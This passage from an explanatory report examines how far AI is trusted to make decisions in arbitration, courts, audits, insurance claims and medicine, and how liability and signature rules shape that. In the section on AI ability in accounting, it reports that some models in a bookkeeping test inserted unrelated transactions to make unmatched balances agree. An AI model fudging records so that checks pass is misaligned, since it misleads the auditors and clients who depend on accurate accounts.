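The same threshold would keep most challenges to a $25,000 AI award out of federal court, so state judges are likely to settle the question first. They may be harder to persuade than the Quebec court was. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg he doubted a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to overturn an award.

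### How far consent goes

Nobody yet knows whether American courts would enforce an award made without a human arbitrator. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, points out that the 1925 Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which supports enforcement when the parties agreed to an AI arbitrator. But she considers enforcement questionable if no person signs off on the award. A startup has been marketing a fully automated arbitrator, called Arbitrus, since 2025.

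Some places already limit what parties can agree to. French law allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator, according to Mayer Brown. California went further in September 2026 with SB 574, which passed 75 to 0 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate, as Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) reports. It forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to the official summary in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). The summary includes no exception for parties who want an AI arbitrator. The law should take effect on January 1, 2027.

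While the bill was pending, Daily Journal predicted that it would make the AAA's system "virtually unusable", and Reed Smith (2026), a law firm, expected it to shut the system out of California arbitrations. The AAA could argue that an arbitrator who reviews every draft delegates nothing, but it seems not to have wanted to test that argument. By July, more than two months before the governor signed the bill, its platform had stopped offering binding arbitration in California, though parties there can still use it for an advisory award.

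California's law may not survive a legal challenge. Horton told Bloomberg that a categorical ban on AI in arbitration risks conflicting with the Federal Arbitration Act, which overrides state rules that interfere with the basic features of arbitration. A ruling against the law on that ground would remove an obstacle in other states too. The date when AI will be allowed to decide arbitrations is hard to forecast partly because a single ruling could move it by years in either direction.

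Consent also means less when one side writes the contract. From about 2010 a private Dutch service called e-Court arbitrated debt cases, many of them for health insurers that had named it in their standard terms. Customers had a month to choose an ordinary court instead. Critics said that software in effect decided the cases and human arbitrators merely signed, which e-Court disputed. Creditors needed a court's permission to enforce its awards, and in early 2018, after critical press reports, judges decided to ask the Dutch Supreme Court to rule on the practice. E-Court then suspended its work.

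The AAA's rules currently prevent companies from imposing AI arbitration through customer agreements, because a respondent can refuse the AI process even if the contract requires AAA arbitration. If the AAA dropped that right, a large company could put AI arbitration into millions of customer agreements at once, and the number of cases could rise quickly. The change would probably also lead to many more laws like California's.

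### Can AI judge a case well?

Most of the early evidence is about predicting rulings. In 2017 a London startup called CaseCrunch invited more than 100 commercial lawyers to predict how Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service had ruled on real complaints about mis-sold payment protection insurance. The software was right 86.6% of the time. The lawyers, who made 775 predictions, were right 62% or 66% of the time, depending on the account of the contest.

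The gap is large, but the task suited software because the ombudsman had decided huge numbers of similar complaints, each with a yes-or-no answer. Many of the lawyers didn't work in that area, and no one was asked to decide a complaint on its merits.

In another well-known result, from 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported that their software predicted outcomes in 584 cases at the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy. This result has a worse problem, because the software worked from the text of the court's own judgments, in which the judges had already selected and described the facts. That is a much easier job than deciding a case from two conflicting briefs, as a judge must.

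Maxi Scherer, an arbitration scholar and practitioner, made the best-known objection to such systems in 2019. She argued that a program can use patterns in past outcomes to estimate a party's chance of winning, but that this estimate isn't a legal reason. Arbitrators normally have to explain their decisions so that the losing party can see why it lost. A program trained on old cases would also tend to repeat their outcomes. Commercial awards are mostly confidential, so there is little data to train on.

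The first part of the objection is weaker now, because language models write reasons as readily as answers. Scherer's supporters can reply that a plausible explanation may not be what produced the result, and the award in *ARIHQ* shows how easily bad reasons can look like good ones. But human judges have the same problem, as an experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn showed in 2016. They gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Some judges read about a sympathetic defendant and others about an unsympathetic one, and the researchers also varied whether precedent supported the conviction. The precedent made no detectable difference. The defendant's character, which was legally irrelevant, changed the rate at which judges upheld the conviction by 45 percentage points, and none of the judges mentioned it in their written reasons.

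In a study published in 2025, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its decisions with those of 31 judges. Unlike the judges, the model followed precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as law students had done in an earlier version of the experiment. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like the judges, but none worked.

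They then repeated a second experiment, by Daniel Klerman and Spamann, in which 61 federal judges had decided which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time. The judges did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

The second result, GPT-5's perfect score, may partly reflect rigidity. Some of the judges had worked under a flexible standard, and those who departed from the expected answer may have been using their discretion to avoid an unfair result. But a company that wants predictable rulings on its contracts may well prefer a rigid judge, and nobody has shown that the judges' departures were wise. Both experiments used short, tidy case files, and both models are older than the strongest ones now available.

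In 2024 the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky ran a less formal test on harder cases, giving Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus the briefs from 37 US Supreme Court cases. It reached the same result as the Court in 27 of them, or 73%. The Court overturns roughly 70% of the decisions it reviews, so a program that always answered "reverse" would have done nearly as well. Unikowsky was more impressed by Claude's written opinions, which he often found more persuasive than the Court's when the two disagreed. This is one lawyer's judgment, and he knew which opinions Claude had written.

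None of these tests shows how well the AAA's system would decide a real construction dispute. The obvious test is to have experienced arbitrators and the AI decide the same files separately, then have other arbitrators grade the awards without knowing who wrote them. But no later event would show which awards were right, the way missed payments show which loans were bad. A system trained on past awards learns to copy past arbitrators, including their mistakes, much as the first mortgage programs copied underwriters.

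### Courts

Estonia's Ministry of Justice has denied ever planning a robot judge, though people usually name Estonia as the first country with one. The story goes back to a 2019 *Wired* article, which reported that the ministry wanted an AI to decide small claims of under €7,000, with a right of appeal to a human judge. In its 2022 denial, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, the ministry said that there had never been such a project, or even the ambition, and that it was looking at ways to automate procedural steps, such as those in payment orders.

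Payment orders are the closest thing to an automated court decision, and Germany has used computers to issue them since the 1980s. A creditor fills in a form stating who owes what. The computer checks that the form is complete, but not whether the debt exists, and court staff deal with the forms it flags. The debtor then has two weeks to object, which can take the case to an ordinary court. If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can ask for an order that bailiffs will enforce.

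For most debtors, this is close to delegation level 4. The software applies fixed rules and weighs no evidence, so we can learn little from it about whether AI could judge a disputed case. But it shows that a legal system will let a machine's output take effect against someone who stays silent, as long as an objection brings in a judge. A court that wanted to give AI more authority could extend this design to small disputed claims, with an AI ruling that stands unless one side asks for a judge. It is uncertain how many people would ask, but hardly anyone appealed in the insurance cases.

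Courts have mostly moved away from letting AI decide disputed cases. China's courts use a lot of software to help judges, but in December 2022 the Supreme People's Court instructed them that AI may not decide cases in a judge's place. The Canadian Judicial Council also forbids judges to delegate decisions to any computer program.

Judges and their staff nonetheless use AI, and not always openly. In 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases noticed serious errors. The judges later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that staff members had used AI tools in drafting the rulings. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show that legislators dropped a requirement for California judges to disclose when they or their staff relied on generative AI for a ruling. The final law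 only directs the body that makes rules for California's courts to revisit its existing standard on the subject.

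## Which parts of an audit does AI perform, and who still makes the judgments?

An auditor forms an opinion on a company's accounts for a whole year, which can include millions of entries, so a large part of the job is choosing what to examine. Software has helped with that choice for years, and in 2026 the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) were giving AI agents more of the related work.

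### Four steps and one contract

Auditors first assess risk by working out where the accounts are most likely to contain a material error, meaning one big enough to mislead an investor. Next they test records and controls, for example by comparing invoices with bank receipts and checking that the company's own safeguards work. They then judge the company's estimates, such as how much a bank will lose on doubtful loans. Finally, the audit firm signs an opinion on the accounts as a whole.

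Suppose a software company sells a customer a license and three years of support for $900,000, starting on the first day of its financial year. The auditors consider such bundles risky and pick this contract to test. Some of the work is checking whether both sides signed the contract, whether the price matches the invoice, and whether the customer paid. A second auditor would get the same answers.

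Someone has to judge how much of the $900,000 the company has earned this year. If the customer could use the license without the support, the two count as separate sales, and the company would book $600,000 for the license at once plus a third of the $300,000 for support, or $700,000 in total. If the software is of little use without the support, the company would spread the whole price over three years and book $300,000 this year. The paperwork is the same in both cases, so $400,000 of this year's revenue depends on how someone interprets it.

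### What the agents do in 2026

In April, EY (2026) announced a global rollout of AI agents to "power 160,000 audit engagements". That is roughly the number of audits run each year on EY's platform, Canvas, not the number that agents perform. Alkan (2026), writing in an accountancy magazine, lists what the agents could do by August, which is mostly project management: help assign tasks, raise review notes, start client requests and answer questions about the audit with references. Agents that gather evidence and write workpapers, the documents that record each test, were due later in 2026, and EY expects agents to support every stage of an audit by 2028.

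EY's auditors already had one AI tool that searches accounting and auditing guidance and another that matches figures in a client's financial statements to EY's own documents, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains* (2025). Richard Jackson, an EY executive, said the firm's coming AI agents would target lower-risk areas of the audit.

The other three firms use AI in similar ways. Since August 2025, PwC's auditors have used a planning tool that pulls in records from the previous audit and updates the client's risks, and other agents support its tests of controls and financial statements. PwC says it will have an "end-to-end" process with AI built in for audits of calendar year 2026, most of which it will sign in early 2027. Agents in KPMG's Clara platform automate routine tasks. Deloitte launched an agent platform, Zora, in 2025, and its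 auditors use generative AI to draft accounting memos and match figures.

The delegation levels below are estimates from the firms' descriptions, which don't include override rates or autonomy shares.

| Step | AI in use | Announced for later | Delegation level now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | PwC's planning tool; risk-spotting tools at EY and KPMG | Wider use at all four firms | 2 |
| Testing records and controls | Matching figures to documents, scanning entries for oddities | EY's evidence and workpaper agents | 2 for conclusions, 3 for which entries nobody reads |
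| Judging estimates | Drafts of memos, searches of guidance | EY's agents to support every stage by 2028 | 1 |
| Signing the opinion | None | None | None |

An autonomy share is hard to define for an audit. EY's platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of accounting entries a year, or almost 9 million per audit. At one line a second, an auditor would need more than a working year to read the entries for an average audit. Auditors therefore left nearly all entries unread long before they used AI, so an autonomy share calculated per entry would be close to 100% for most big companies. The share would be informative only if it counted conclusions, such as whether reported revenue is correct.

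### Software that picks the sample

The most revealing account of where AI might take over comes from a regulator. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees auditors in the UK, published guidance in March 2026 with worked examples from a hypothetical firm. One of them, in the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), is about revenue contracts:

1. A language model reads every contract and extracts terms that may signal risk, such as bonuses, refunds or unusual length.
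2. It evaluates the terms that need interpretation, such as whether two promises in a contract are separate sales. If it isn't confident, it asks an auditor.
3. A calculator turns the results into a risk score for each contract.
4. The auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

Nobody reviews the scores contract by contract, and the auditor checks only whether the overall result fits her understanding of the company. The decision to leave a low-scoring contract alone is therefore at delegation level 3, but she still decides how much revenue a high-scoring contract has earned. Guided cervical smear machines divide the work in much the same way.

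Suppose a company has 2,000 contracts, of which 20 misstate revenue, and the auditor has time to test 60. A random sample of 60 would include at least one of the 20 only about 45% of the time. If she used AI scores to choose the sample and it included 16 of the 20, she would do far better. But if she found no errors in 60 random contracts, she could conclude (by the same rule as for Utah's prescription reviews) that the error rate across all 2,000 was probably below 5%. A clean result from 60 contracts that the AI chose implies much less about the other 1,940, because the AI may have missed a type of error that its designers never listed. Testing a few randomly chosen low-scoring contracts would guard against that with little extra work.

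The FRC accepts this kind of trade-off. Its guidance allows a firm to tolerate more mistakes from an AI tool if the audit as a whole becomes less likely to miss a material error. The FRC is more cautious in a second example, in which AI summarizes the minutes of board meetings. The hypothetical firm still has an auditor read the minutes herself (delegation level 1), because it doubts that current models are consistent enough. Much of the difference is probably because an auditor can read a year's minutes in a few hours, while reading 2,000 contracts would take months.

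### A name on the opinion, and a file behind it

In the UK, a partner signs the audit opinion in her own name on behalf of the firm. In the United States, the firm signs but must also name the lead partner in a public filing. The rules attach a person to each opinion because someone who can lose her license and reputation has a strong reason to refuse to sign a doubtful one. Software has no license or reputation to lose, and AI has not changed these rules. The UK regulator, the FRC, states in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) that "the human auditor is always accountable".

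Even without AI, the partner on a large audit reads only a small part of the file and relies on her team for the rest. EY's agents can already raise review notes. Once EY has agents that write workpapers too, software could both write a workpaper and comment on it before any person reads it closely. The people who do read it may also know less than today's reviewers. Marc Welters, who chairs the Dutch association of IT auditors, told Alkan that junior staff will increasingly judge machine-generated findings on tasks that used to train them, such as reconciling accounts.

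The audit file is the main protection against careless approval. According to a guide from CalCPA, the society of California's accountants, US standards for private company audits require a file that lets an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand what the team did and why it reached its conclusions, and a note that "AI tool was used" isn't enough. The standards for listed companies contain a similar rule. Inspectors, a new audit firm or a court may need to retrace the work years later, when the original team has moved on.

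This is harder with a language model, which can give different answers to the same question. In the FRC's contract example, the team's file records which contracts the tool picked, the risk signals it found in each and the tests the auditor performed, while the firm keeps the technical records centrally. CalCPA reports that American inspectors have faulted firms that used AI to find odd accounting entries but didn't record how they had calibrated the tool or dealt with its false alarms. Inspectors count the missing records as a deficiency even if the tool was right.

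### What regulators have said, and what nobody measures

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the main American audit regulator and inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Its *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) describes conversations between its staff and large firms about generative AI. The firms were using it mainly for administration and research, and some barred it from audit procedures. They expected AI to assist auditors rather than replace them.

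The firms have since gone much further, but the rules have barely changed. New PCAOB requirements on technology-assisted analysis apply to audits of 2026 accounts. They oblige auditors to investigate items that software flags, but they aren't specific to AI. CalCPA notes that firms are relying on their own reading that older standards permit AI, which the PCAOB hasn't formally confirmed. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that dozens of organizations wrote to the board in spring 2026 about its priorities, and that several audit firms asked for guidance on AI. In June the board set up a process for firms to consult it (Hagy, *PCAOB sets up firm consultation process*).

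PCAOB officials have raised different concerns about AI. In December 2025, George Botic, then acting chair, warned that relying too much on AI could weaken auditors' skepticism and judgment (King & Spalding, *PCAOB Acting Chair Botic Delivers Remarks at the AICPA Conference*, 2025). A month earlier, board member Christina Ho had complained that the regulator was falling behind on AI (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). The current chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but said in September 2026 that it can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, *PCAOB's Logothetis*, 2026).

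Neither the FRC nor the PCAOB has published a measurement of how AI affects audit quality. For its *Thematic Review* (2025), the FRC asked the six largest UK firms how they approve and monitor automated tools, including the few that then used AI. None of the firms formally measured the tools' effect on quality. They mostly counted how many teams used a tool, typically to manage software licenses. Those answers date from 2024, and the FRC urged the firms to do better. The PCAOB publishes the share of inspected audits that were deficient, but doesn't report it separately for audits that relied heavily on AI.

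The closest thing to a measurement of AI's effect on audits is a 2022 study by Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues, which used more than 310,000 résumés to estimate how much 36 large audit firms had invested in AI staff. A firm with AI investment one standard deviation higher was 5% less likely to have a client restate, or correct, its published accounts. This is a correlation, and firms that hire AI specialists may be better run in other ways. The study also predates language models.

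### The sharp fall in deficiencies

In August 2026 the PCAOB published its 2025 inspections of the largest firms, and the results had improved greatly. The figures below are the percentages of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. They come from Jenkins's *AI* (2026), a post on a corporate law site.

| Firm | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|
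| EY | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 16% | 9% |
| Deloitte | 14% | 9% |

EY credited the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, including AI. But the results predate the generative and agentic tools EY introduced in 2026, so those tools can't have caused it. EY had also made changes that had little to do with AI, according to Bloomberg Tax. It dropped some clients, standardized how its teams work, gave difficult accounting questions to central specialists and moved more than two-thirds of the work to before the client's year-end.

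A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) argues that the PCAOB may have grown lax. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees it, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. In 2025 the PCAOB published a study explaining that year's smaller improvement, but it published none in 2026. It dated all four firms' 2025 reports the same day, but the 2026 dates were spread over nine weeks, possibly because firms were privately contesting findings. The post puts the combined deficiency rate at 8%, compared with the 14–17% expected if the earlier trend had continued. (The four rates in the table average 9%.) The post concedes that it is speculating about a confidential process.

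Inspectors probably raised few findings in the first place, so the low rate is unlikely to be the result of the new board removing findings at the end. EY said in October 2025 that it expected a rate below 10%, and Botic reported a preliminary fall across the large firms that December. The new chair and another new member didn't take office until February 2026. Inspectors may still have been less strict than before, since they worked through 2025 while Congress debated abolishing the PCAOB.

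The post also calculates that chance alone would produce EY's improvement about once in 6,000 times. With 64 audits inspected at each firm, that is correct if each year's audits are chosen at random, but they aren't. Logothetis called them a "non-statistical sample", as quoted in CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. If inspectors picked easier audits in 2025, the rate would have fallen even with no change in how auditors and inspectors worked.

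Britain offers a rough comparison because the same networks dominate its market. CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026) reports that 79% of the 116 audits in the FRC's 2026 review needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as a year earlier. The FRC grades differently and its sample includes smaller firms, but a breakthrough in how the Big Four audit worldwide should have improved inspection results in both countries.

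The most likely explanation is a mixture of real improvement and some change in how the PCAOB chose or judged audits. EY's reforms were real, and the large firms had been improving for two years, but reforms at EY don't explain why all four firms improved so much at once. The 2025 rates are therefore probably not good evidence that AI makes audits better. Later rates may not be comparable, because Logothetis wants inspections to concentrate on firms' quality-control systems instead of on a handful of individual audits.

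### Can AI do the work?

The published tests cover accounting better than auditing. In 2023, David Wood and more than 300 co-authors gave ChatGPT over 25,000 questions from university accounting exams. It got 47% right, compared with an average of 77% for students, but did relatively well on auditing questions. A year later, Marc Eulerich and colleagues tested ChatGPT models on practice questions for four professional qualifications, including the US CPA license. The older model, GPT-3.5, averaged 53%. With worked examples and access to tools, GPT-4 averaged 85%, enough to pass every exam.

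A 2025 test by Penrose, an accounting software startup, was closer to real work than exam questions, which supply all the relevant facts and have one right answer. Penrose gave several models a software company's actual records, had them close the books each month for a year, and compared the results with a human accountant's. The best models stayed within about 5% of her figures for the first few months, but their mistakes accumulated until the books were more than 15% off. When the balances didn't match, some models brought in unrelated transactions to make them agree, which is the kind of behavior auditors exist partly to catch.

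The strongest models are now much better than any of these, so the scores understate current ability. The tests also measure little of audit judgment, however able the model, because nobody could mark an answer about the $900,000 contract as right or wrong the way Penrose marked a bank balance. Experts don't provide a firm standard either. In a 1974 experiment, Robert Ashton asked 63 auditors to rate the strength of a payroll system's controls from the same case descriptions, and the average correlation between two auditors' ratings was about 0.7. An AI could disagree with an auditor about as often as another auditor would, and the disagreements wouldn't show which of them was wrong.

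### Why mistakes take years to appear

Auditors get much less feedback than mortgage lenders, and most of it comes from inspections. Judging by BDO's *ARAQ (Annual Review of Audit Quality) report* (2026), the FRC's July 2026 results include audits of accounts with year-ends from June 2024 to March 2025, so they came out 16 to 25 months after the year-end. American results take about as long. EY's 2026 agents will mostly affect audits that it signs in early 2027. Inspectors would review those audits in 2027 and publish the results in 2028, the year by which EY expects agents to support every stage of an audit. So EY will have to decide how far to extend its agents before it sees the first inspection results on them.

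Inspectors also examine only a sample of audits, and they mainly check whether the file contains enough evidence, which does not establish whether the audit opinion was correct.

An auditor's wrong judgment usually becomes public only if the company restates its accounts or collapses, or a whistleblower comes forward. KPMG approved the 2016 accounts of Carillion, a British construction company, in March 2017. Carillion's revenue depended on estimates of how its long contracts would turn out, and that July it wrote down their value by £845 million. It collapsed in January 2018. In October 2023, more than six years after KPMG approved the accounts, the FRC fined it £21 million over its Carillion audits. If Carillion's contracts had gone better, the poor audit work might never have come to light.

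Even when the outcome is known, it may not show whether the auditor judged well. Suppose a bank sets aside $10 million for doubtful loans, its auditor agrees, and the loans eventually lose $25 million. The estimate may have been careless, or it may have been reasonable before an unexpected recession. To find out whether AI judges such estimates better than people do, a researcher would need hundreds of estimates, several years of loss data and a way to separate poor judgment from bad luck.

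When audit firms try out a new AI tool, they often have teams do the ordinary procedure in full as well, according to the FRC's guidance. Firms could count how often the tool and the team agree, and publish the figures within months. These would measure how well AI imitates auditors, including their mistakes.

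## How do liability and signature rules change the pace?

An audit firm or hospital that has measured how often its AI is wrong still needs to know what each mistake will cost. Much of that cost depends on the law, which determines who can sue and whether the person who signed the decision has to pay.

### When delegation pays

Suppose an organization can have either a person or an AI decide each case. Let $c$ be the cost of handling one case, $p$ the chance of an error, and $L$ the average amount an error costs the organization in compensation, fines, legal fees and lost customers. Delegating to the AI saves money when

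$$c_{AI} + p_{AI}L_{AI} < c_H + p_H L_H$$

A small insurance claim might cost $40 to handle with a person and $2 with an AI. If both make errors on 1% of claims and a human error costs $2,000, the person costs $60 per claim, $40 for her time and $20 for her errors. The AI is cheaper as long as each of its errors costs less than $5,800, or 2.9 times the cost of a human error.

Suppose a treatment decision takes $400 of a specialist's time, one decision in 1,000 is wrong, and each human error costs $1 million. The specialist then costs an average of $1,400 per decision, including $1,000 for errors. An AI that costs $2 per decision and errs equally often is cheaper until each of its errors costs just under $1.4 million, about 1.4 times as much as a human error.

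The specialist's time costs ten times as much as the adjuster's, so the AI saves far more on each treatment decision, yet it can bear much less extra liability. When both err equally often, delegation pays as long as

$$\frac{L_{AI}}{L_H} < 1 + \frac{c_H - c_{AI}}{p\,L_H}$$

The fraction on the right is the labor saved divided by the expected cost of errors. It is 38/20 for the claim and 398/1,000 for the treatment. High-stakes decisions are therefore more sensitive to any rule that makes an AI's error cost more than a person's.

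A more accurate AI can make up for a legal disadvantage. If it erred half as often as the specialist, it could do so even if each of its errors cost $2.8 million. But the hospital would have to know that the AI's error rate was no higher than one in 2,000. By the rule of three used for Utah's pilots, the hospital would need about 6,000 cases without an error to be reasonably sure.

A signature rule adds a labor cost to the AI's side of the inequality. If an adjuster spends $10 worth of time reviewing each of the AI's claim decisions and her review catches no errors, the break-even cost of an AI error falls from $5,800 to $4,800. If she signs without reading, the rule costs the insurer almost nothing. Signature rules slow formal delegation, but they slow the actual transfer of authority only if someone checks that reviewers read the decisions they sign.

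### Who pays in each field

Arbitrators are almost never liable for their mistakes. American courts give them much the same immunity from lawsuits as judges, and English law protects them unless they act in bad faith. The main sanction is annulment, which falls on the winning party. The Quebec health authority that won *ARIHQ* lost its award because of the arbitrator's invented citations. If using AI saves the parties $2,000 and repeating an annulled arbitration would cost $10,000, AI saves money on average as long as it adds less than 20 percentage points to the risk of annulment. This wide margin suggests that, for small disputes, fear of annulment matters less than getting both sides to agree to use AI.

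Audit firms are responsible for their opinions, however they reach them. A client can sue for negligence, and a regulator can fine the firm and bar the partner. Investors usually face a harder test. In the United States they often have to show that the auditor knew of a misstatement or was reckless, and British auditors generally owe their duty to the company, not to individual shareholders. If an AI tool misses a fraud, a court or regulator will probably ask whether the firm was careful in choosing, testing and supervising the tool. Large audits resemble the treatment decision in the model because serious errors are rare, expensive and slow to be discovered.

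In most American states, a policyholder whose insurer unreasonably refused to pay can sue for bad faith and win more than the claim was worth, sometimes including punitive damages. People insured through an employer's health plan usually can't, because federal law limits them to the unpaid benefit and legal fees. Even where bad-faith claims are possible, few people bring them. If an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 claims of $2,000 each and one denial leads to a $500,000 award, the award costs it an average of $500 per denial, while it keeps $2,000 on each.

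Software may change that calculation by making mistakes uniform. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million female employees sue as one group, largely because individual managers had used their own discretion in deciding pay and promotions. An insurer has a similar defense if its adjusters use their own judgment, but a weaker one if it put every claim through the same program. The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict, for example, covers members in 21 states.

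Medicine has the least settled rules. Malpractice liability has long depended on whether a clinician met the standard of care, but it is unsettled how that applies when software contributed to the harm. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a clause can leave the legal risk with the clinician if the developer keeps its product at delegation level 2, where a person reviews every case. The clause makes less sense at level 3, because no doctor decides before the AI's decision takes effect.

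The American Medical Association asked in November 2026 for laws that would shield physicians from liability when they use AI products as intended, and that would make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance. It also wants hospitals and insurers to be liable for harm from products they require doctors to use. The association has an interest in moving liability away from its members, but it is right that a doctor often can't check whether an AI worked from incomplete lab results.

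European patients may find it easier to hold the developer liable. EU countries must apply a new product liability directive to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive counts software as a product, so a person injured by a defect can claim compensation without proving negligence.

Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a different approach, which Utah has drafted for its 2027 legislative session. If an AI system acts before a clinician reviews its output, the draft would treat whoever controls the system, including the developer, as a health care provider that patients can sue for malpractice. A patient could recover the full amount from any one controller. Waivers like Doctronic's could not remove that liability.

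Under the draft, a clinician who reviews an AI output before acting on it would be presumed to have met the standard of care even if the output was wrong, unless a reasonable provider would have caught the error. The draft's definition of review excludes checking samples, checking after the output has reached the patient, confirming only that a form is complete, and letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it. It also excludes review by a clinician with too many cases, too little time or too little information. These exclusions come close to a legal definition of nominal review, and if Utah enforced them, hospitals could no longer satisfy a signature rule at almost no cost.

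| Field | Who answers for a wrong decision | Usual sanction | How AI may change the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | Hardly anyone; arbitrators are immune | Annulment, which the winning party bears | Adds a new ground for challenging an award |
| Auditing | The firm, and sometimes the partner | Fines, bans and negligence suits, often years later | One faulty tool could affect many audits |
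| Insurance claims | The insurer | Payment of the claim, plus extra damages for bad faith in some cases | Uniform errors make group lawsuits easier |
| Medicine | The clinician and often the hospital | Malpractice damages | May move liability to the developer, but courts haven't settled when |

### What mock jurors think of doctors who overrule AI

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, so researchers have tested how potential jurors might react. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults read one of four versions of a story. A hospital's AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. Her doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms her. Participants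 rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries. The table gives the average ratings for three of the groups.

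| AI's advice | Doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejects | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejects | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |

All three groups rated the doctor who rejected standard advice lowest. More surprisingly, when the AI's advice was nonstandard, participants in 2020 rated the doctor who followed it and gave five times the usual dose slightly higher than the doctor who ignored it and gave the standard dose. By 2023 that difference had almost disappeared among Americans, and German adults slightly preferred the doctor who gave the standard dose.

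Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common. In the American results, the penalty for rejecting standard advice instead fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. The two surveys recruited people and worded the question differently, so the fall may not reflect a change in attitudes, but the replication provides no evidence that the incentive is growing.

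Both experiments have the same limitations. Participants read a short story in which harm had already happened, and they heard no arguments from expert witnesses. The hospital in the story already used the AI, so neither experiment tests whether a hospital lowers its liability by adopting AI. The 2020 study also excluded about a third of the people who finished it, mostly for failing comprehension checks, though including them didn't change the results.

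In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University tested whether jurors would find a radiologist liable. More than 1,300 people judged a case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). Some read a version with no AI. Others read that an AI had also missed the problem, or that it had found it, and some of these were also told the AI's error rates.

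Nonalgorithmic reports that in the brain bleed case, 56.3% of readers sided with the patient when the story included no AI. The share was 72.9% when the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed, and 50% when the AI had missed it too. With roughly 130 people reading each version, chance could easily explain the drop from 56% to 50%, but it is unlikely to explain the rise to 73%. A radiologist who disagrees with a correct AI can therefore be more likely to be found liable than one who has no AI.

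The penalty disappeared when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, with only 48.8% siding with the patient. In a real trial, a defense lawyer would have to present the false alarm rate to the jury, and the patient's lawyer would presumably present a figure that made the AI look more accurate.

The same group then tested whether the order of work matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes their March 2026 experiment, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI flag. Nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty if he read the scan once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% if he had also read it beforehand. Reading every scan twice takes the radiologist longer than working without AI, so the legally safest arrangement may save no labor.

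Agreeing with the AI is the easier way to avoid blame. Grayson Baird, a co-author, said that disagreeing is too risky for radiologists, and that patients then bear the burden of unneeded scans and tests. A hospital's override rate could fall for this reason even if its AI had not improved.

### What insurers will cover

If liability insurers charged extra for AI decisions, the premium would indicate how much they expected the errors to cost. So far, many insurers are excluding AI instead. In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses for injuries and damage to others. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and advertising or personal injury "arising out of" generative AI.

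Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April to use these forms or their own equivalents. The headline overstates the evidence, which is 2,369 records in state filings, because one filing could end up on thousands of policies or on none. The Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusions told Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler she expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will hold back or charge more to cover the risk.

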